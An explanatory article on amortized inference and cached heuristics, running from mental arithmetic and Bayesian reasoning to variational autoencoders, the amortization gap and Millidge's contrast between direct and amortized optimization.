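# Amortized inference and cached heuristics in brains and trained neural networks

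## Working out an answer and having one ready

A mind or machine that has to answer many related questions can work out each answer from scratch, or it can learn a fast mapping from questions to answers and reuse it. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science call learning such a mapping amortization, after the accounting practice of spreading one large cost over many years. Amortization can save a great deal of computation, but a mapping learned on familiar questions can give wrong answers to unfamiliar ones. Some researchers suspect that many errors made by humans and artificial neural networks arise this way.

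In mental arithmetic, the same person works out some answers and has others ready. Most adults have no answer ready for 17 × 24 and work it out in steps: 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses this problem in *Of 2 Minds* as his model case of slow thinking. In his account, a person recalls the procedure learned at school, carries it out in order, and has to hold the intermediate results in mind. Asked for 7 × 8, the same person usually says "56" at once.

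The difference in effort is visible in the pupils. In 1964 Eckhard Hess and James Polt reported that five people's pupils widened by an average of 10.8% for 7 × 8 and 21.6% for 16 × 23. The sample was very small, but de Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess*, repeated the test with 182 participants and again found that pupils widened more for harder products in the seconds before the answer. Marquart and de Winter (2015), in *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response*, had 30 people rate their own workload from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 21 for the easiest products and 49 for the hardest.

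Recall and calculation mix more than the two examples suggest. *Questions and Answers about Multiplication Fact Research*, by pershmail, quotes the abstract of two studies in which undergraduates described how they solved single-digit multiplications. They reported plain recall on only about 80% of trials. Some worked out 6 × 7 by recalling 6 × 6 and adding 6. Working out 17 × 24 also usually relies on recalled products, such as 4 × 7 = 28.

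Memorizing a product such as 7 × 8, instead of working it out each time, saves time only if the product comes up often enough. Suppose that working it out takes ten seconds, recalling it takes one, and memorizing it takes five minutes. Memorizing then saves time overall once the product has come up 34 times. The 36 pairs of digits from 2 to 9 come up constantly, but there are 4,095 pairs of two-digit numbers, and few people meet 17 × 24 often enough to make memorizing it worthwhile. Ishita Dasgupta's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality*, makes the general point that reusing answers is worthwhile only where similar queries (problems a system has to answer) recur, because storing and retrieving old answers also takes resources.

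Dasgupta distinguishes what a person could work out from what the person has worked out. Anyone who knows the rules of mathematics has, in principle, every theorem that follows from them, but will work out only a few of the proofs. She calls the rules "potential" knowledge and the finished proofs "realized" knowledge. Amortization reduces the computation needed to get from the rules to the results. In *Memory as a Computational Resource* (2021), Dasgupta and Samuel Gershman review evidence that people reuse past computation in arithmetic, planning, mental imagery and judging probabilities.

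### Beliefs and evidence

Probability judgements need a standard of correctness, as multiplication has one in the right product. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the degree of belief that a reasoner should hold in a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $d$:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, the belief before the data. $P(d \mid h)$ is the likelihood, how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The result, $P(h \mid d)$, is the posterior. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to one.

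Suppose someone wakes to a wet lawn and wonders whether it rained. It rains on one night in five. The lawn is wet after 80% of rainy nights and, because of dew and sprinklers, after 20% of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it rained is 0.8 × 0.2 divided by (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), which is one half.

With two rival hypotheses the same rule turns into an addition. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and in logarithms

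$$\log \frac{P(h \mid d)}{P(\text{not } h \mid d)} = \log \frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)} + \log \frac{P(d \mid h)}{P(d \mid \text{not } h)}$$

The posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. For example, if the odds of rain before looking outside are 1 to 4, the prior log-odds are −2 in base 2. A wet lawn is four times as probable after rain as after a dry night, so seeing one adds 2. The total is 0, or even odds. This form is useful for studying people because an experimenter can measure how much weight a person gives to prior beliefs and how much to the evidence. A correct reasoner gives each a weight of one. Psychologists use the term "base-rate neglect" for giving the prior too little weight.

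The rule is short, but applying it can take too much computation. A doctor who considers 20 diseases, any of which a patient may or may not have, faces $2^{20}$ combinations, a little over a million, and the sum in the denominator runs over all of them. With 30 diseases, it runs over more than a billion. Exact inference is therefore infeasible for most interesting problems, so brains and computers have to use an approximate posterior, $Q$, in place of the exact one, $P$.

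To speak of a good or bad approximation one needs a measure of the distance between $Q$ and $P$, and the common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In words, it is the average, over the hypotheses as $Q$ weights them, of the logarithm of how far $Q$ overstates or understates each one:

$$D_{KL}[Q \,\|\, P] = \sum_h Q(h \mid d)\, \log \frac{Q(h \mid d)}{P(h \mid d)}$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the exact posterior for rain is 50%, the divergence is about 0.19 bits for someone who believes 75% and about 0.92 bits for someone who believes 99%. Swapping $Q$ and $P$ can change the value, which becomes about 0.21 bits in the 75% case.

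The formula contains the exact posterior, which can't be computed, but Dasgupta describes the standard way to minimize the divergence without it. The divergence equals a sum that involves only $Q$ and the joint probability $P(h, d)$, plus $\log P(d)$. The joint probability is the prior times the likelihood and is easy to compute, while $\log P(d)$ is the same for every $Q$. A program can therefore search for the $Q$ that minimizes the sum without knowing $\log P(d)$.

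### Choosing by search

The textbook rule for decisions is also simple to state but takes a lot of computation to follow. The classical rational agent lists the available actions, works out how good and how likely each one's possible outcomes are, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. In practice this is a search that generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. In planning, each candidate is a whole sequence of actions, so the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of steps. Ten possible actions at each of six steps make a million plans.

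A chess player facing a new position has to search, at least a little. Kahneman lists finding a strong move among the things a chess master does automatically after long practice. The master still knows the rules and could search, but often doesn't need to.

### Neural networks

An artificial neural network computes its answer through a long series of arithmetic steps. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes modern networks as made of units that each combine their inputs linearly and then apply a fixed nonlinear function. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 computes the weighted sum 1 − 3 = −2. A common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so the unit outputs 0. If the second weight were 0.5, it would output 2.5. Each layer of units passes its outputs to the next, and the last layer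 gives the network's answer. Brains inspired this design, but it leaves out most of what real neurons do, including signaling with electrical spikes.

The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers set their values through training rather than by hand. A program gives the network an example, compares its output with the correct one, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times with other examples. The finished network answers by whatever rule its parameters came to encode because that rule lowered the error on the training examples. Dasgupta notes that her distinction between potential and realized knowledge blurs in artificial systems.

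Nearly all the computation happens during training, after which the parameters normally stay fixed. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and for inputs of the same length it takes the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is trivial or very hard.

A language model is a network that takes a text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. To produce an answer, software picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the model answers "17 × 24" with 408 immediately, all the calculation has to happen in the few runs of the network, or forward passes, that produce those digits. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, the later passes have those intermediate results as input. This written working is called a chain of thought. It is one form of test-time reasoning, the extra computation a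 system does for a single query after training. Other forms include searching over candidate answers and sampling many attempts. None of these changes the model's parameters. Each step in the chain still comes from learned forward passes, just as a person working out 17 × 24 relies on a remembered 4 × 7.

### Coherence

A single probability judgement is harder to check than the answer to a multiplication problem, because it may rain after a 10% forecast even if the forecast was good. Even without knowing the truth, though, one can check whether a system's judgements agree with one another. Judgements are coherent when they agree in the way that the rules of probability or consistent preference require.

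Suppose a person puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and, on another occasion, puts the chance that it stays dry at 60% too. These add up to 120% instead of 100%. Anyone who bets by these numbers will think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells that person both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

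Preferences can fail in a similar way. A traveller might prefer a holiday in Athens to one in Berlin, Berlin to Cairo, and Cairo to Athens. Starting with a ticket to Athens, the traveller will pay a dollar to swap it for Cairo, another to swap Cairo for Berlin, and a third to swap Berlin for Athens. This cycle, called a money pump, leaves the traveller with the original ticket and three dollars less, and it can be repeated.

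Real people would probably notice the second time round, and few holiday sellers know enough about their customers to try it. The examples still matter because the fault is in the set of answers and does not depend on any fact about the weather or Cairo. Coherence does not guarantee good judgement, since a forecaster in the Sahara who says 90% rain and 10% dry every morning is coherent. People often miss incoherence because the conflicting answers come at different times, or to differently worded questions, and nobody compares them.

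### When an error may be good value

From the late 1960s on, experiments by Peter Wason, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others showed that people break the rules of logic, probability and expected utility in predictable ways. The resource-rational view is that such errors can result from using limited mental resources well, rather than from simply being bad at reasoning. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as reasoning and deciding by strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) define the worth of a heuristic, a quick rule of thumb, as the expected value of its result minus the expected value of the time and effort it takes. By this measure, a rule that is sometimes wrong can be better than one that never is. For example, someone who hopes to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may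 take the second without looking at the other five, because everything it can pay lies between $5.50 and $9.75. One of those five may be better, but checking them takes time and effort. Dasgupta points out that finding the best trade-off between accuracy and effort can be harder than the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that people never work out this trade-off on the spot, because evolution and learning have mostly done so beforehand. They also write that it is "too early to know" how resource-rational people really are, and cite work by Holmes and Cohen in which people gathered more evidence than was optimal before making simple perceptual decisions.

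Limited computation can produce errors in more than one way. A person may calculate afresh and stop too soon, or may skip the calculation and reuse an answer or rule that worked well on earlier queries. Errors from reuse should depend on the person's history, so changing what someone has practised on should change their mistakes. In *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality*, a summary of her thesis, Dasgupta claims that reuse goes wrong when the present query is not representative of past experience, and that this explains a vast range of known human biases. Neural networks learn nearly everything from training examples, so the same account might apply to them. Do learned shortcuts cause errors in both people and neural networks, and can more computation at the time of answering remove those errors?

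In people, at least, more time to think often fails to correct a wrong first answer. In experiments described in The Psychologist, participants gave a fast answer to a reasoning problem and then had as long as they liked to reconsider. In about half of cases they started with a wrong answer and kept it, and in about 10% they changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they corrected roughly one in six of their wrong first answers. Even when people correct an answer, the shortcut that produced it may remain. Kahneman's example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which fins on the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. Someone who has measured the lines will say they are equal but still see one as longer.

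## What amortization is, and what it is not

A recognition model is a learned mapping that turns an observation directly into an approximate posterior. It can be written $Q_\phi(h \mid d)$, where $d$ is the observation, $h$ is a hypothesis and $\phi$ stands for the mapping's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Amortized inference means choosing one set of parameters to serve every query:

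$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p(d)}\Big[ D_{KL}\big[Q_\phi(h \mid d) \,\|\, P(h \mid d)\big] \Big]$$

Here $p(d)$ is the query distribution, which gives how often each query comes up. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over queries, weighted by that frequency, and "arg min" picks the parameters that make the average smallest. The alternative is to solve a separate problem for each query when it arrives:

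$$Q^*_d = \arg\min_{Q} \; D_{KL}\big[Q(h) \,\|\, P(h \mid d)\big]$$

This second formula has no average and no shared parameters, so the work done on one query does not help with the next. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such algorithms memoryless. Answering the same question twice takes them as much computation as answering two different questions.

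Because the divergence is averaged over queries, an error on a common query counts for more than the same error on a rare one. Suppose a recognition model puts the chance of rain after a wet lawn at 75% when the correct figure is 50%, a divergence of about 0.19 bits. If 32% of mornings bring a wet lawn, as with the probabilities given earlier, the mistake adds about 0.06 bits to the average. If wet lawns make up one query in a hundred, it adds about 0.002 bits, and training is unlikely to correct it if doing so makes the answers to common queries less accurate. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, propose that people have a recognition model of this kind, which adapts to the queries they meet.

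The definition also covers problems other than inference. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) starts from any objective $f(y; x)$, where $x$ describes the problem and $y$ is a candidate answer. In controlling a robot, for example, $x$ could be the angles and speeds of the joints, $y$ the torque to apply at each joint, and $f$ could measure how badly the robot misses its goal. An amortized method learns a function that predicts the best $y$ for each $x$. It learns this from a distribution of problems, which an ordinary solver doesn't have.

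### When the training pays for itself

If training costs $T$, and a query costs $c$ to solve afresh and $a$ to answer with the learned mapping, the mapping pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{T}{c - a}$$

queries. For the memorized product, this rounds up to the 34 uses worked out earlier. Amos reports a far larger speed-up for a network that models images of handwritten digits. Its learned mapping handled a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. If training the mapping took an hour, it would pay for itself after about 450 batches. A million batches would take about 93 days from scratch and under seven minutes with the mapping.

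This calculation assumes that both methods give equally good answers. If the mapping makes more mistakes, the resulting losses reduce the saving per query and may eliminate it. A change in the queries can also require new training, which raises $T$. But a mapping that generalizes, unlike a memorized product, saves time on new queries that resemble the old ones.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the name. In 1995 Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel described the Helmholtz machine, named after the nineteenth-century scientist who thought of perception as unconscious inference. It has a generative model, which produces patterns from hidden causes, and a recognition model, which works back from a pattern to its causes. Computing a pattern's exact probability is infeasible, so training raises a quantity that is easy to compute:

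$$\log P(d) - D_{KL}\big[Q_\phi(h \mid d) \,\|\, P(h \mid d)\big]$$

Because the divergence is never negative, this quantity never exceeds $\log P(d)$. Raising it makes the generative model fit the patterns better, brings the recognition model closer to the exact posterior, or does both.

People recognize words and objects in a few hundred milliseconds, yet their perception often looks like probabilistic inference in a complicated model, which takes a computer many steps. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) proposed that people and robots face many similar problems and can share computation across those problems. They called this setting amortized inference.

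One example from Stuhlmüller and colleagues is the brightness of a surface. The light that reaches the eye depends on how strongly the surface is lit and how much it reflects, so a light meter can give the same reading for white paper in shade and grey paper in sun. Calculating the light from its causes is easy. To infer the illumination from the light, a program can simulate many surfaces and count how often each level of illumination produced a given amount of light. Stuhlmüller and colleagues prove that these counts converge on the exact conditional probabilities as the number of simulations grows.

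They also tested the method on a network of 120 variables, 15 of them observed. The program learned from ten inference problems and then had to solve a different one. With little training, proposing new values for up to 20 variables at once worked worse than a standard method that changes one at a time, but with more training it reached accurate answers faster. Because the learned guesses could be biased, the program treated each as a proposal and accepted or rejected it using a rule based on the original probability model.

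Around the same time, other researchers developed the variational autoencoder, a neural network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an input into an approximate posterior over hidden causes, and the decoder turns causes back into an input. *Everything Is Prediction* (Polson, Sokolov and Soyer, 2026) describes the encoder as replacing a separate optimization for each input with a forward pass. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman) treats both lines of work as one strategy, which is to "learn from past inferences, so that future inferences run faster". Amos notes that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns actions from rewards, arrived at the same methods without calling them amortization.

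### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, applies the contrast to AI systems in general. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer to each new problem. A chess program does this when it builds a tree of moves and replies from the current position and picks the best branch. An amortized optimizer has learned a function that maps problems to good solutions, and only has to evaluate that function on each new problem.

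A comment on the post compares two ways of using a reward model, a network that scores answers. Developers can have a language model write many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, or they can adjust the language model's parameters until its first answer tends to score well. Both procedures use the same scores, but the first does the computation when a question is asked and the second does it during training.

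With more computation, a direct optimizer can search deeper, so a chess program needs only the rules and enough computing power to play arbitrarily well. A purely amortized player would have to see millions of games. Millidge argues that with unlimited computation, the direct optimizer finds the optimal solution, while the amortized one gives the best estimate of what its training data imply. He gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The training data contain no such book, but they do contain people speculating about what it might say, and a better model of the data would imitate those people better.

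For this reason, Millidge expects the two kinds of system to differ in safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before, so its safety depends on having the right objective. An amortized system should mostly stay close to the behaviour in its training data. Its developers can influence it through the data as well as the reward, and Millidge thinks sudden jumps in ability are less likely. The main risk is misgeneralization, where the learned function gives weight to dangerous behaviour that the data did not support.

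Several commenters thought he had made amortized systems sound too safe. One objected that "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling", including the behaviour of a very capable and dangerous agent. Another pointed out that developers can use extra computation to generate more experience. A large enough dataset would include the unwanted solutions that a direct search would have found, and removing them might be as hard as restraining the search. A third asked how measurements on familiar inputs could predict errors on unfamiliar ones. These objections weaken the general claim considerably, because staying close to the training data is reassuring only if the data are safe and the new situations resemble them.

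Most capable systems mix amortized and direct optimization, though the distinction still holds. One commenter regards them as ends of a spectrum, and Millidge thinks a mainly amortized hybrid is the most likely design for advanced AI, although he is "highly uncertain". The Go program AlphaGo searches for moves, using learned functions to suggest promising ones and estimate the value of positions. Amos calls a model semi-amortized if it uses the objective while computing its answer, for example by improving a learned first guess in a few steps. The accept-or-reject rule of Stuhlmüller and colleagues does something similar. Millidge also counts a written chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimization.

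Training might also produce a network that searches internally. Millidge thought the fixed length of a forward pass made a powerful internal search hard to implement, though he allowed that one could spread across several passes. A commenter replied that nobody knows which architectures a search requires. Finding out whether a trained network searches internally takes experiments on the network, because the way it was trained doesn't settle the question.

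### Neighbouring ideas

Gershman and Goodman treat caching as a simple form of amortized inference, but an exact cache helps only when a query, or part of one, is repeated. They give the example of a blotchy black-and-white picture that most people struggle to make out. Once people find the dalmatian in it, they recognize it immediately whenever they see the picture again. A stored answer alone can't explain this, because the head and eyes keep moving and each glance poses a slightly different query, so something must also carry over to similar queries. Gershman and Goodman also distinguish amortized inference, in which people store the conclusions they drew, from theories in which people store past examples and judge new cases by their similarity to them.

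Polson and colleagues use the term sequential inference for updating beliefs as new evidence arrives. For example, someone may revise the chance of rain after hearing the forecast, again after seeing the wet lawn, and again after noticing a dry street. These updates all belong to one problem, whereas amortization spreads computation across problems. Engineers can combine the two by training a network to perform the update and running it whenever new data arrive.

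A recognition model outputs a posterior, not a prior, and the prior is also different from the query distribution. Suppose neighbours phone a meteorologist only when their lawns are wet. Every query is then about a wet lawn, but it still rains on one night in five, and the right answer to each call is still 50%. A learned mapping does absorb a prior from its training, though. After a move from a dry climate to a rainy one, someone using Bayes' rule would only have to change the prior probability of rain, but a network trained on simulations of the dry climate will keep giving answers suited to it unless the network receives the climate as an input.

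The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies rules of thumb that deliberately ignore most of the available information. To judge which of two cities is larger, someone using his "take-the-best" rule checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has a top-division football team, and decides by the first clue that differs between the two. The rule takes a minute to explain and is not designed to approximate a posterior. The boundary between such rules and amortized inference is not sharp, though, because people have to learn which clues are reliable. Someone who has learned the order from thousands of comparisons has amortized that part of the work.

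Innate reflexes are also fast and take little computation. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a company paper about training models to give shorter answers, describes evolution as compiling useful priors into reflexes over many generations. The comparison is reasonable, but people do not learn to blink when something touches the eye, so blinking is not amortization if the term covers only learning within a lifetime or a training run.

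### Some hard cases

For the lawn problem, a lookup table with two entries is enough: 50% if the lawn is wet and about 6% if it is dry. This table satisfies the formal definition of amortization. Each query has its own entry, so minimizing the average divergence is the same as minimizing each divergence separately, and the answers are exact. But the table does not generalize, so the entry for wet lawns is no help with a frosty one.

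Stuhlmüller and colleagues compared a table of counts with a regression model on a network of 12 variables. The regression model did much better after a few training examples because it generalizes between cases. With enough examples the table became more accurate, because the regression model could not represent the exact probabilities.

A simple thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees responds quickly without searching, but it does not amortize anything, because its designer chose the rule and experience never changes it. A controller that learned when to switch on by reducing fuel use and discomfort over many days would count as amortizing, even if it ended up with the same threshold and behaved identically. If it kept learning, the two devices would behave differently after a year in another climate.

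A chess master's first impression of a position counts as amortization to the extent that years of play and study shaped it, while the checking that follows is direct optimization.

A language model that answers without writing any reasoning also seems to fit the definition, since it uses the same fixed parameters for every query. The exact posterior is the difficult part of the definition. It is clear what the mapping approximates in the case of rain and lawns, but much less clear for a network that learned by predicting the next word.

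### Is the word only an analogy for language models?

Nobody trained language models to copy precomputed exact posteriors, so one could object that calling a quick answer amortized implies a long deliberation that never took place. DatologyAI uses the term for short, correct model answers, but acknowledges in a footnote that amortized inference has a precise technical meaning and that its own use is an analogy.

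The objection is wrong to assume that amortization needs worked answers. A mapping can learn by imitating solved problems, but it can also learn from scores on its own proposals. In Amos's notation, the second kind of training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\big[ f(\hat{y}_\phi(x); x) \big]$$

where $\hat{y}_\phi(x)$ is the answer that the mapping proposes for problem $x$. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) uses the same form of training and notes that it requires no true solutions. A darts player learns in a similar way, by seeing where each dart lands, without anyone calculating the ideal throw. The encoder of a variational autoencoder never receives an exact posterior either.

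Training without solutions still needs an objective whose minimum is the right answer. Language models usually learn by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If $p$ is the true probability of each next word $y$ after the text $x$, and $q$ is the model's, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x)\big] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big[p(y \mid x) \,\|\, q(y \mid x)\big]\Big]$$

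The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. Training can reduce only the second term, which is a divergence averaged over queries, like the one in the definition of amortized inference. This divergence takes the approximate and exact distributions in the opposite order, so the two objectives penalize some errors differently, but both divergences are zero only when the distributions agree.

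A perfect predictor has to do Bayesian inference because text comes from many sources, and the earlier words are evidence about which source produced it. Suppose, as a simpler case, that each text is two flips of a coin picked at random, where half the coins are fair and half always land heads. Of 1,000 sequences, about 500 come from the trick coins and are all heads. Of the 500 or so from fair coins, about 250 begin with heads, and about 125 of those have heads again. So about 750 sequences begin with heads, and about 625 of them, or five in six, have heads again.

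Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one head, the probability of a trick coin is 2/3, and the probability of another head is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. A network that learns from many such sequences gets its lowest log loss by predicting 5/6, although nobody has told it that there are two kinds of coin. In general, with $z$ for the hidden source,

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid z)\, p(z \mid x_{1:t})\, dz$$

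The second factor is a posterior over sources. A network that predicts the next word perfectly must give the same probabilities as this calculation, whatever steps it uses.

This gives "amortized" a literal meaning for language models, but Polson and colleagues make explicit that a real network only approximates the Bayesian prediction, which exactly minimizes the objective. The clearest case is a prior-data fitted network, whose developers train it on artificial datasets drawn from a prior they chose, so they know which posterior it should approximate. Nobody can write down the prior for a language model, but researchers can still test whether its predictions behave as Bayesian predictions should. If a set of examples carries the same information in any order, the order should not affect the prediction. In real language models it often does, and Polson and colleagues conclude that the models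 pass such tests only in part.

A second qualification is that the posterior concerns the text, so the most probable next word need not be the right answer to a question. For 17 × 24, an ideal predictor would give 408 by far the highest probability because most people who wrote down the product had multiplied correctly. The training data then do contain the results of the writers' deliberation. DatologyAI similarly says that training on selected data amortizes human work already latent in the data. If most writers had made the same mistake, the ideal predictor would give that mistake the highest probability.

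## The amortization gap

A recognition model can give a poor answer because its answers have to take a simple form, or because one set of parameters has to serve every query. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) measures the accuracy lost to each constraint. It calls the loss from the simple form the approximation gap and the loss from sharing parameters the amortization gap.

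The brightness example, in which white paper in shade and grey paper in sun give the same reading, illustrates both. Someone who sees the reading and thinks the lighting is strong should also think the surface is dark, so the two hidden causes are correlated in the exact posterior. Many recognition models can only output a factorized Gaussian, which is a separate, uncorrelated bell curve for each hidden cause. Suppose the exact posterior is Gaussian with a correlation of −0.9. The best factorized Gaussian then diverges from it by about 0.83 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.) Training the recognition model for longer can't remove this divergence, and the total may be larger if the model's shared parameters put the bell curves in the wrong place for this reading.

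### Deriving the two gaps

The derivation starts from the rearranged divergence introduced earlier, with $\mathcal{L}[Q]$ for the part that a program can compute:

$$D_{KL}[Q \,\|\, P] = \log P(d) - \mathcal{L}[Q], \qquad \mathcal{L}[Q] = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\big[\log P(h, d) - \log Q(h)\big]$$

The usual name for $\mathcal{L}[Q]$ is the evidence lower bound. An answer with a higher bound is closer to the exact posterior.

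Let $Q_\phi$ be the encoder's answer to a query and $Q^*$ the best answer of the permitted form to that same query. The total loss, or inference gap, is $\log P(d) - \mathcal{L}[Q_\phi]$. Subtracting $\mathcal{L}[Q^*]$ and adding it back splits the loss in two:

$$\underbrace{\log P(d) - \mathcal{L}[Q_\phi]}_{\text{inference gap}} = \underbrace{\log P(d) - \mathcal{L}[Q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[Q^*] - \mathcal{L}[Q_\phi]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

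In terms of divergences from the exact posterior, this is

$$D_{KL}[Q_\phi \,\|\, P] = D_{KL}[Q^* \,\|\, P] + \Big(D_{KL}[Q_\phi \,\|\, P] - D_{KL}[Q^* \,\|\, P]\Big)$$

Neither gap can be negative. The approximation gap is a divergence, and divergences are never negative. The amortization gap can't be negative because the encoder's answer has the permitted form, so it can't be better than the best answer of that form. In the brightness example, the approximation gap is 0.83 nats, so if the encoder's answer has a divergence of 1.2 nats, the amortization gap is the remaining 0.37 nats.

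The amortization gap is how much worse the shared mapping does than an answer fitted to the single query, whatever the cause. The network may be too small to represent the right mapping, or large enough but poorly trained. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) counts the loss from incomplete training separately, as an optimization gap, while Cremer and colleagues' measurements include it in the amortization gap.

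### How large the gaps are

Cremer and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR (colour photographs, which they reduced to one bit per colour channel). To find the best factorized Gaussian for an image, they ignored the encoder, started from the prior, and adjusted the mean and variance of each dimension in small steps until the bound stopped improving.

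Nobody can compute $\log P(d)$ exactly for these models, so the researchers used two sampling methods that each give a lower bound on it and kept the higher result. On simulated images they could also compute an upper bound. The two bounds agreed to within 0.1 nats for digits and clothes, and to within 1 nat for photographs. Fitting each image separately is slow, so they measured the gaps on 1,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and only 100 from CIFAR. The average losses were:

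| Images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Amortization gap as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

Each nat lowers the bound on an image's probability by a factor of about 2.7. The photographs contain about four times as many binary values as the other images, which probably explains part of the increase in nats, but not why the amortization gap also makes up a larger share of the total. The comparison covers only three collections and uses a different type of network for the photographs, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

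The researchers also trained models with much more flexible answers, which could include correlations and several peaks. On the photographs, this reduced the approximation gap from 14.75 to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap rose from 37.47 to 42.12. The total loss fell by only 8.5 nats because better answers were available but the shared encoder did not produce them.

The approximation gap was small partly because training also adjusts the decoder, and it favors decoders whose posteriors the permitted answers can match. On MNIST, Cremer and colleagues fitted the best factorized Gaussians to two trained models. The gap to $\log P(d)$ was 24.6 nats for a model trained with flexible answers and 1.43 nats for one trained with factorized Gaussians. Larger decoders could adapt more, and the approximation gap was 3.90 nats for a decoder with no hidden layers and 1.63 for one with four. When the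 hidden causes are real, as with light and surfaces, training can't adjust them to suit the recognition model, so the approximation gap might matter more than it did in these experiments.

### Larger encoders

If a shared mapping is too simple, a larger network should do better. Cremer and colleagues repeated the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments with 500 units in each hidden layer of the encoder instead of 200. The amortization gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The sum of the amortization and approximation gaps fell by only about half a nat on Fashion-MNIST, because the approximation gap rose from 3.06 to 3.65. The researchers had also retrained the decoder, which changed the exact posteriors.

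In another experiment, they kept the true posteriors fixed by training a model on MNIST and freezing its decoder. They then replaced its encoder with new ones that had no hidden layers and could only compute weighted sums of the pixels. With factorized Gaussian approximate posteriors, the approximation gap was 1.91 nats and the amortization gap was 43.22 nats. With a more flexible family of approximate posteriors, the amortization gap fell to about 13 nats.

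This looks odd because a more flexible form should reduce the approximation gap, which was less than 2 nats to begin with. But the flexible form also has its own trained parameters, which make up for some of the simple encoder's limitations. Cremer and colleagues point out that other researchers may have credited improvements to a more flexible form when the real cause was a more capable mapping from inputs to distributions.

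These figures all come from images that the encoder had trained on. To test new images, the researchers trained models on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and tracked the gaps on 100 training images and 100 held-out ones. The approximation gap was about the same on both, but the encoders did worse on the held-out images because they had overfitted, learning details of the training images that did not carry over. An encoder with three layers of 500 units gave a much lower bound on held-out images than a smaller encoder with flexible answers. The two models' estimates of $\log P(d)$ were similar, so the difference came from the larger encoder being worse at inferring hidden causes in new images.

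### Restricting the mapping

If large encoders overfit, a restricted one might give better answers to new queries. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) tested this on three small image datasets in *Amortized Inference Regularization*. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training but keeps the posterior of the original image as the target, so the encoder has to give similar answers for similar images. Another limits the size of the network's weights, which also keeps small changes in the input from sharply changing the output.

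Under simplifying assumptions, including an encoder of unlimited capacity, Shu and colleagues prove that the best encoder averages the parameters of the training images' posteriors, giving more weight to nearby images. More noise spreads the weight over more images, and with extreme noise every image would get the same output. The right amount of noise is therefore somewhere between none and extreme, and the researchers chose it by testing on images outside the training set.

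On new MNIST images, adding noise reduced the inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats. On Caltech 101 Silhouettes, which contains object outlines, it fell from 28.90 to 23.40. On Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. The decoders assigned a higher probability to new images in all three cases. The inference gap combines the approximation and amortization gaps, so these figures don't directly show how much each one changed.

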